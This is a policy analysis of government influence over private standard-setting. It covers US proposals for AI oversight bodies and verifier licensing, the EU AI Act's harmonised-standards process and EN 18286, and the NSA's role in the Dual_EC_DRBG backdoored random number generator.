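The choice of agency would affect how a finished standard is reviewed. The SEC has reviewed private rules for decades but has little experience testing AI models, so it might check only that the body had followed its procedures. The Treasury has a direct interest because Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could damage the banks. It would probably examine the content of the tests more closely and give more weight to the risks that worry banks most.

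The SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry, and FERC has much the same relationship with NERC, so Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with such authority is too narrow. In each case, Congress wrote the supervisor's powers into law, partly for constitutional reasons. A president could set up a voluntary body by executive order, but its tests would need another legal basis to bind anyone.

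The administration drafted such an order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also described the plan as stalled on 28 August.

A September Wall Street Journal report, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, republished by Hindustan Times, explained why. It reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each told Trump they had concerns about the plan. They worried about who would sit on the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many other executives supported the concept, but Trump did not agree to it. Musk had approved of the general idea in July, when he called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful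 framework overall", but he did not approve of this version.

This account rests on unnamed sources, but the reported objection is plausible. The three executives cared less about whether an agency could approve or amend the tests than about who would write them. Long terms, an independent majority, and a limit on seats held by any one company's former staff might have reassured them. Public descriptions of the draft do not mention such safeguards.

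The White House chose the Accord instead, so the six companies decide which standards to adopt, and officials have no finished text to approve or return.

### An agency that can stop a release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to make the final decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under it, a federal agency could block a model's release from the system's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* quotes a 12 September blog post in which Amodei argued that regulating all US frontier companies was the best way to slow development, because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

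An agency could refuse to let a company release a model that had failed the test in an independent body's standard, and still have no say over the standard. The FAA already works partly in this way. In 2017 it replaced many detailed design rules for small aeroplanes with broader safety goals, and it has since accepted standards from ASTM International, a private body, as ways of meeting them. Manufacturers can propose another method, but the FAA still decides whether the aircraft may fly.

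The arrangement becomes less independent if passing the standard does not decide whether a model can be released. If the agency often blocked models that had passed, or allowed the release of models that had failed, developers would soon study the agency's preferences and ignore the body's tests. The agency could guard against this by publishing its reasons each time it departed from a test result. Otherwise, developers would have to guess the reasons, as they did after the June export-control order on Fable 5.

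Trump has so far refused to create such a power. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes the executive order on frontier models that he signed in June. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before release. The final order cut this to 30 days, kept it voluntary, and made clear that it did not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. Hassabis's first stage, with its voluntary review of up to 30 days, fits that policy, but his compulsory stage and Amodei's plan do not.

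### Licensing verifiers instead of standards

California and some members of Congress have chosen a different approach, in which the government decides who may assess an AI company and leaves much of the method to the assessor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The law directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their expertise and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. They may take payment from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

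The agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire a verifier, but if someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives the state some influence over standards, since a method the agency has identified may help a company in court and another may not.

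A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires. They may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

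Newsom soon decided that this timetable was too slow. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the date in SB 813, and the main work on the auditor registry is due by 1 December 2027. State agencies had until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether frontier developers should have to accept verifiers inside their laboratories. California has enacted its scheme but has not yet designated anyone under it.

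The federal version is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An opinion newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, gives the fullest account of its thresholds. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they had followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

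This gives verifiers a great deal of discretion. They must decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question, whereas an auditor can compare a company's conduct with the company's own document. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that companies and verifiers would be held to account by a single public standard requiring adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. It also sees competition among verifiers as an advantage, because they could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work had failed.

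Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent for a government that endorses private bodies but has little say over their decisions. The SEC has recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and banks and investors used their ratings to meet legal requirements. The companies that issued the bonds usually paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A 2006 law had strengthened the SEC's oversight of the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

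A frontier developer choosing among verifiers would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one. The government could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers itself, or by making several test the same model and publishing where they disagreed. It could also revoke licences, but this works best when failures are frequent and easy to observe. A verifier might approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong, and revocation would then be too late.

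Revocation can also threaten verifiers' independence. California's agency must consider any conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of a verifier. These grounds are sensible, but an official could use them against a verifier that embarrassed the government by failing a popular model or passing one the government wanted to stop. A right to appeal to someone outside the agency would help prevent the state from influencing verifiers' conclusions even when they are free to choose their methods.

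The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next House, which her party will control.

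## The European arrangement for AI Act standards

The European Union has relied on private bodies to write standards for its product laws since 1985. Lawmakers set broad "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not injure a child, and leave the technical detail to the standards. The European Commission requests each standard and decides whether the finished text gets legal effect. Like FERC, the American grid regulator, it can refuse a text but cannot rewrite one. Unlike FERC, it can write its own rules if the private bodies fail, but it cannot make them accept a request.

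The AI Act uses this system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applicants. General-purpose models come under the Code of Practice for now. The first standard to pass through every stage was EN 18286, on quality management. Article 17 of the Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data handling, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the standard turns these duties into controls that a company can adopt and an auditor can check. The standard took almost three years and five months to go from the Commission's first request to legal effect.

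### The request

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it on 23 June 2025 to match the final law. A committee of officials from the member states votes on each request, so the Commission cannot issue one alone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas:

1. risk management
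2. the quality and governance of datasets
3. record-keeping through automatic logs
4. information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management
10. conformity assessment, meaning checks that a system or a supplier meets the rules

The request is detailed. It defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the standards may not contradict any definition in the Act. Each standard must include an annex that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The drafters must consider the costs for small companies and gather expertise on fundamental rights. But the request sets no minimum performance levels. For accuracy, it requires suppliers to choose, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, and leaves the private bodies to work out how.

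The Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC handles electrical technology and CEN handles most other fields. They may refuse a request, but refusing the 2025 version would have left the 2023 version in force. They must report on progress every three months and give the Commission access to their project plan.

Before the drafting of EN 18286 was far along, the Commission had also ruled out the easiest way of meeting its request, which was to adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards, but the Commission found this one unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses the risk of harm to other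 people. A company could manage the first kind of risk well by insuring itself against lawsuits from people its software had wrongly rejected, but the insurance would not prevent the rejections.

This decision probably shaped EN 18286 more than any later comment from an official. The Commission was interpreting a definition that lawmakers had written, rather than simply imposing a preference, but nobody on the drafting committee voted on the decision.

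### Drafting in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who write drafts in working groups. The convenor of the quality management group comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms.

The European Commission takes part as an observer. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write the text. The Commission also said it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" as long as a standard followed the proper procedure and matched the law.

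These observers have more influence than most. Five of the seven work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act and helps decide whether a finished standard should have legal effect. If one of them told a working group that a clause would not satisfy the Act, the experts would take a large risk by keeping it. The Commission regards this influence as a benefit because early advice prevents later rejections.

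In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Comments about structure leave most decisions to the experts, but comments about detail can have more influence on what they decide. For example, if a draft asks for "appropriate" testing and the Commission wants something an inspector can verify, the committee has to choose a method or threshold that it had avoided choosing, though the Commission does not make the choice itself.

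The Commission also has some financial influence. It gives Small Business Standards an average of €1.65 million a year for standards work in all fields, and smaller sums to organisations representing consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Without this money, companies would face fewer opponents in the committee. But the convenor of the group that wrote EN 18286 came from an organisation that depends on Commission grants. There is no public sign that the Commission used those grants to affect the text.

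Outsiders would find it hard to detect such pressure because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what. Nobody has published a case in which JTC 21 knowingly kept a clause that the Commission opposed, so outsiders have no open disagreement from which to judge its independence.

### Public enquiry, national votes and the 2022 reform

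CEN and CENELEC issued the draft of EN 18286 for public enquiry on 30 October 2025. At this stage each national body collects comments from anyone in its country who is interested, sends them to the committee and votes on the draft. Usually, the committee then revises the text and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. The Commission has no vote in either round.

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, a text needs support from at least 55 per cent of the national bodies that vote, and the supporting bodies must represent at least 65 per cent of the population of the voting countries. If only the 27 EU members voted, Germany and France together would represent about 34 per cent of the population, just short of the share needed to block a standard, but they could block one if a country the size of Austria joined them.

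A 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation protects the role of the national bodies. It applies to standards that the Commission has requested, and reserves three decisions for representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse a request;
- whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The reform mainly targeted a third European organisation, ETSI, which writes telecommunications standards. Companies from around the world join ETSI directly, and larger companies have more votes. The Commission argued in its 2022 standardisation strategy that this gave some large corporations too much say over standards that support European law, in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. It worried especially about companies based outside Europe.

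The amendment changed little for JTC 21, because national bodies already made these decisions in CEN and CENELEC. Companies can still send experts to the working groups and lobby the national committees that decide how each country votes. The amendment also did not give the Commission a vote. In its AI request, the Commission left ETSI in a supporting role and told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account, especially on cybersecurity.

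CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced that the two organisations had approved EN 18286 in June 2026. They published it in July.

### Assessment and citation

A published European standard has no special legal force until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether the text satisfies the request and the law. In many fields it relies on outside specialists, known as HAS consultants, for this assessment. For the AI Act, its own staff do the assessment with help from its research centre, using the consultants' checklist.

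According to the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the standard should not reinterpret the law. The Commission can cite a standard, refuse to cite it, or cite it with restrictions. A restriction removes the legal benefit from part of the standard but does not change its wording. The EU's earlier "carve-out" from the international accounting rules worked in much the same way.

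Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Three months is quick, probably in part because officials had long been involved in the drafting. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that suppliers who follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17.

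Because of this presumption, a regulator that doubts a company's quality management has to show why following the standard was not enough. A company may use its own system instead of EN 18286, but it must then prove that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act also lets suppliers of some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, assess their own products if they apply the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they must pay an outside body to do it.

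Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, but it still cannot change the standard's text.

### Missed deadlines and the October 2025 measures

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline |
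| 30 October 2025 | Draft of EN 18286 issued for public enquiry |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

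In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026. When the Commission adopted its new request in June 2025, it nevertheless set a deadline only ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

The size of the task is part of the explanation. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and notes that the Act calls for standards in areas with no established practice. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, many of the experts were new to writing standards. Meeting the Commission's demands must also have taken time, since the committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and had to deal with the comments from the February 2025 review.

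The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which the national bodies sit, responded on 30 September 2025 by pausing the registration of proposals for new AI standards that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the pause would last until the committee had dealt with the comments from the public enquiry. The boards conceded that some of the postponed proposals met a market need. The Commission's request therefore temporarily took priority over subjects that companies or campaigners wanted to raise, even though the Commission had no power to order this.

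The second step, in mid-October, was more controversial. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for final comments. Second, if a standard received a favourable vote at public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the second vote and publish it. The committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

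According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reported opposition from several key people involved. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the working groups and the public would still see every draft.

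The critics had a strong point about the second vote. Normally a national body can support a draft at the enquiry stage, ask for improvements and check at the second vote that the committee has made them. Under the fast procedure, a yes vote at enquiry could put the unimproved text into force, so a body with serious objections would have to vote no and risk further delay. Although national bodies kept the formal decision, most of the experts lost influence over the wording, because the smaller drafting group would show the working groups nearly complete texts shortly before a deadline.

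The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to address the delay but did not impose these measures, which the two bodies adopted "in consultation with institutional partners". Its pressure on the procedure appears to have been effective. This is weaker evidence of pressure on the content, since the speed at which a committee writes a standard does not determine how strict the standard is.

The delay eventually led to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table. It cites the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

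The Commission originally proposed that the duties should begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This was sensible, because if the start date had depended on the standards, companies with experts in JTC 21 could have delayed their duties by prolonging the discussion, and the Commission could have moved the date by deciding when the standards were good enough. With fixed dates, a company that delays a standard may have to comply without it.

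By early December 2026, the only AI Act standard known to have been cited was EN 18286, which covers how a supplier organises its work. There was still no cited standard for the requirements that deal most directly with the AI system, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Unless the Commission extends its request, it will probably have to issue a new one for any standards unfinished at the end of February 2027.

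### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when a standard is missing or inadequate. These are technical requirements that bring the same presumption of compliance as a standard. Two conditions apply. First, CEN and CENELEC must have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed the deadline, failed to follow the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time.

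To use this power, the Commission must consult an advisory forum of outside interests, and a committee of member states can block the proposed specifications. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

Common specifications put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do. A company may choose another method, but it must justify that the method is at least equivalent. Common specifications are the fallback, in Romer and Rosenthal's terms, and the Commission controls them. Companies therefore have a reason to help JTC 21 finish a text they can accept.

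How much influence the Commission gains depends on whether the committee believes the Commission would issue common specifications. The committee has some reason to believe this, because the Commission has issued them under EU medical device laws, including for certain high-risk blood tests. The missed deadline of August 2025 also satisfied part of the legal test in Article 41 for issuing them under the AI Act.

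But the Commission would struggle to write specifications for every area on its list. It would have to answer questions that a large committee had failed to settle in several years, and then defend its answers before the member states. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), it should also consider technical complexity before treating a delay as grounds for intervention. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

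That answer greatly weakened the threat as a response to delay, but not as a response to poor content. An expert in JTC 21 could reasonably conclude that a late standard would bring complaints, while one that ignored the Commission's reading of the Act might lead to a government text. The threat was weaker for EN 18286 because Article 41, as enacted in 2024, covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models but does not list the quality management duty in Article 17.

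So far, common specifications have not given the Commission control over JTC 21. The committee missed two deadlines, and lawmakers postponed the duties. The threat of issuing common specifications would come much closer to control if the Commission had a finished alternative ready and told the committee which clauses to adopt to avoid it, as it did with the accounting board in 2008. Nothing on the public record suggests it has done this for AI.

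### The *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* judgments

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have complicated the Commission's position. Both treat a harmonised standard as part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it and sells copies.

The first ruling, in October 2016, arose from a damaged youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The contractor sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret a European standard for such materials.

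The Court of Justice normally interprets only the treaties and acts of EU institutions, but it held that it could interpret this private standard. It reasoned that the standard implemented an EU directive, that the Commission had requested it and monitored the work, and that its legal effects followed from publication of its reference in the Official Journal. It also held that the presumption of compliance under the directive did not oblige the Irish courts to treat the rock as being of acceptable quality under the sales contract.

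In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

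The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings when it complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about the AI standards. It argued that texts with the force of law need a process as open as lawmaking. Among other things, it wanted the Commission to publish the minutes of JTC 21's meetings and the names of its experts' employers.

### Whether the judgments lead to closer control

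*James Elliott* gives the Commission a clear reason to supervise standards more closely. If a cited standard is part of EU law, someone harmed by a bad standard can blame the Commission for citing it, and a court may examine whether the Commission checked it properly. The reasoning is slightly circular, since the Court relied partly on the Commission's supervision when it treated the standard as law, and that legal status then became a reason for more supervision.

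The Commission's behaviour since 2016 supports this argument. It has revised its template for requests, written guidance for officials who check standards, and begun to cite standards through formal legal decisions instead of notices. It told the Ombudsman that it keeps improving its reviews "to avoid legal challenges". It also linked its strong presence in JTC 21 to the closer oversight that followed the judgment.

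The European Commission has also changed how it describes its own role. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it stressed that it was not responsible for the technical content of standards, though it could decide whether to endorse them. Thirteen months later, after the Ombudsman had asked how this fitted with the *James Elliott* judgment, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but still insisted that the technical content belonged to the standards bodies.

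The judgments only partly explain the Commission's involvement. Its power to request, assess and refuse standards comes from a 2012 regulation, adopted four years before *James Elliott*. The AI Act also gave the Commission an urgent practical reason to follow JTC 21 closely, because companies were facing legal duties with no agreed way to meet them. It would probably have sent officials to the meetings even without a court ruling.

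The Court did not require the Commission to write standards or choose between technical methods. The Commission can carefully check that a standard covers all the Act's requirements for human oversight and still let experts decide how a supervisor should intervene when a system makes a mistake. But officials worried about litigation might treat a technical disagreement as a legal defect, and demand one precise test where several would work because a single test is easier to defend in court. JTC 21 would have little choice but to comply, since a standard the Commission has not cited is worth much less to the companies that use it.

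*Public.Resource.Org* concerns openness more than control. The Commission reads it narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes are not law because a standard has no legal effect before citation. It says it must therefore refuse access to those documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

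Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing minutes would give government more influence over the committee's procedure but would also let outsiders see whether officials were using their observer seats to dictate content.

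The ruling on access could still increase the Commission's influence by changing how standards bodies are funded. National standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, and people may stop buying texts that they can get free from the Commission. If sales fell far enough, the bodies might need larger EU grants. The Commission, which already requests their standards and decides which ones to cite, would then also provide more of their funding.

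## Influence without a formal power

Because JTC 21's papers are confidential, outsiders would not see any pressure from Commission officials, but they know much more about an older case. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and also helps protect American ones. In the 2000s it persuaded three standards bodies to adopt a random number generator whose output it could very probably predict. It did not have to order them to do so. Leaks, freedom of information requests and an official review later exposed many of the details.

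### Three routes to implicit control

A standards body that knows less about a subject than its government adviser may accept advice, good or bad, that it cannot check. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security specialist, gives an example in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor consulted NSA on the Data Encryption Standard, which adapted an IBM design. The published version had a much shorter key than IBM's design and some unexplained internal changes, and cryptographers were suspicious of both. Years later, researchers found that the internal changes protected the standard from an attack they had not known about, although the shorter key did weaken it. At the time, outsiders could not tell which change was the improvement.

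Secret information is harder to handle, because hiring better specialists does not help if they cannot see the evidence. If an agency tells a committee that classified intelligence makes a clause necessary, the members have to trust the agency or risk ignoring a real danger, and most will probably trust it.

The third route is to threaten legislation or lost business. The accounting boards changed their rules in 2008 and 2009 after politicians threatened to legislate, and companies writing standards under the White House Accord know that Congress could replace those standards with a law. Governments are also large customers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the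 move "Orwellian". The dispute did not involve a standards body, but a company that sells to the Pentagon might remember it when an official asks a standards committee to change a draft.

| Route | What an outsider can see | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superior expertise | Who proposed a clause, and whether the body has its own specialists | The body keeps the clause after independent experts object, without doing its own analysis |
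| Secret information | References to briefings or findings that members cannot publish | Members change position after a briefing and give no reasons that outsiders can check |
| Threat of law or lost business | Officials' statements, contracts and the dates of decisions | The body reverses itself or skips its usual procedure soon after a threat |

Even the evidence in the last column can have an innocent explanation, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. Internal records are usually needed to settle the matter.

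### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect data. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the encryption. Most of these numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random input into a long series of numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is one of these generators.

It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of multiplying such a point by a whole number to reach another point on the curve. The multiplication is easy, but working backwards from the two points to the number is practically impossible. Each step of the generator has three parts:

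1. It multiplies *P* by its current secret number and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *s*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s*.
3. It takes the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.

Whoever chose the points may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Someone who knows *d* can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict every later output. Nobody else can work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, so nobody else can detect the back door just by reading the standard.

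### How it entered three standards

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs much of the generator's history. Dual EC first appeared in a draft by X9, the American committee for financial standards, which works under ANSI's rules. NSA, one of many members, contributed Dual EC and another generator, while NIST supplied the editor and concentrated on its own methods.

In 2003 an ISO committee was well advanced on a separate standard for random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on ISO's draft, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft, which included Dual EC and NSA's two points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. Bernstein and his co-authors call this a "blunt takeover". The United States had only one vote, so other countries must have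 agreed, but it had a replacement text ready when others had sent mostly minor corrections.

NIST published its own version in June 2006, with Dual EC as one of four generators. It named two NIST employees as authors, and no document published at the time seems to have identified NSA as the source of Dual EC. An employee of the security company Entrust had presented the method at a NIST workshop in 2004, although several NSA staff attended.

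Several people noticed problems before and after publication:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method, where *Q* came from | Johnson answered that NSA had "kyboshed" a safer way of choosing it and that he could not discuss this publicly |
| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the X9 committee about the possible back door | NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way"; the standards gained an optional method for making new ones |
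| March and May 2006 | Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was not properly random | NIST published the method unchanged |
| August 2007 | Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the back door at a large cryptography conference | NIST kept the method, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers |

The response in 2005 changed little, although it looked like a compromise. NIST's text recommended NSA's points and warned against using others. Products also had to include NSA's points to pass the government validation tests required to sell encryption to federal agencies. In 2014, NIST knew of nobody who had asked to validate other points.

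The 2006 response to the bias may have mattered even more. The simplest way to reduce the bias was to drop more bits from each output. Every extra bit dropped doubles the number of possibilities someone using the back door has to try, so dropping another hundred would have made the back door useless. NSA argued that the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

### What emerged in 2013

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. According to the New York Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual EC, a random number generator, and one memo called the effort to win over the international standards body "a challenge in finesse". Within days, NIST advised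 against using Dual EC, and it later removed it from the standard.

By then, more than 50 validated products included Dual EC, although many may never have used it. It was the default in RSA's software library BSAFE. In December 2013, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

The case against NSA is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the number *d*. NSA chose the points, resisted both changes that would have closed the back door, and had a programme for creating such back doors.

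### What NIST's review recommended

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, who each wrote a report. NSA, the agency under suspicion, was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release, so it had some control over what the experts could read.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the method. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST negligent and said he lacked the documents to decide whether it had been complicit.

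The committee's main recommendations in July 2014 were that NIST should:

- hire more cryptographers and bring in academics and other outside experts;
- continue to seek NSA's advice, but be able to assess it and reject it when warranted;
- ask for changes to the legal duty to consult NSA wherever it hindered independent work;
- choose standards through open competitions where appropriate, and document its decisions better.

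Individual experts went further. Felten wanted NIST to design standards in which nobody could hide a back door, and Lipner wanted it to avoid any component whose origin it could not explain. Lipner also said that when NSA had evaluated a standard in secret, NIST should publish an unclassified evaluation with consistent results.

Felten also examined a 1989 agreement between NIST and NSA. It set up a joint working group to review NIST's security techniques before publication and barred action until the agencies had resolved any dispute, if necessary by going to the president. He thought NSA might have read this as a veto. A 2010 agreement dropped the clause, four years after NIST had published Dual EC. NSA probably did not need a veto over Dual EC, because NIST's staff gave way without a formal dispute.

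### Why open procedure did not prevent it

NIST published a draft, held a workshop and took comments. This process partly worked, because outsiders found both flaws. But NIST had no elliptic curve specialists on its staff, so when outside researchers and NSA disagreed, it relied on NSA to decide who was right.

NIST also put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Its staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. Their answer to the first question depended on how much they trusted NSA, but they could have answered the second from the mathematics alone, which Ferguson had already explained.

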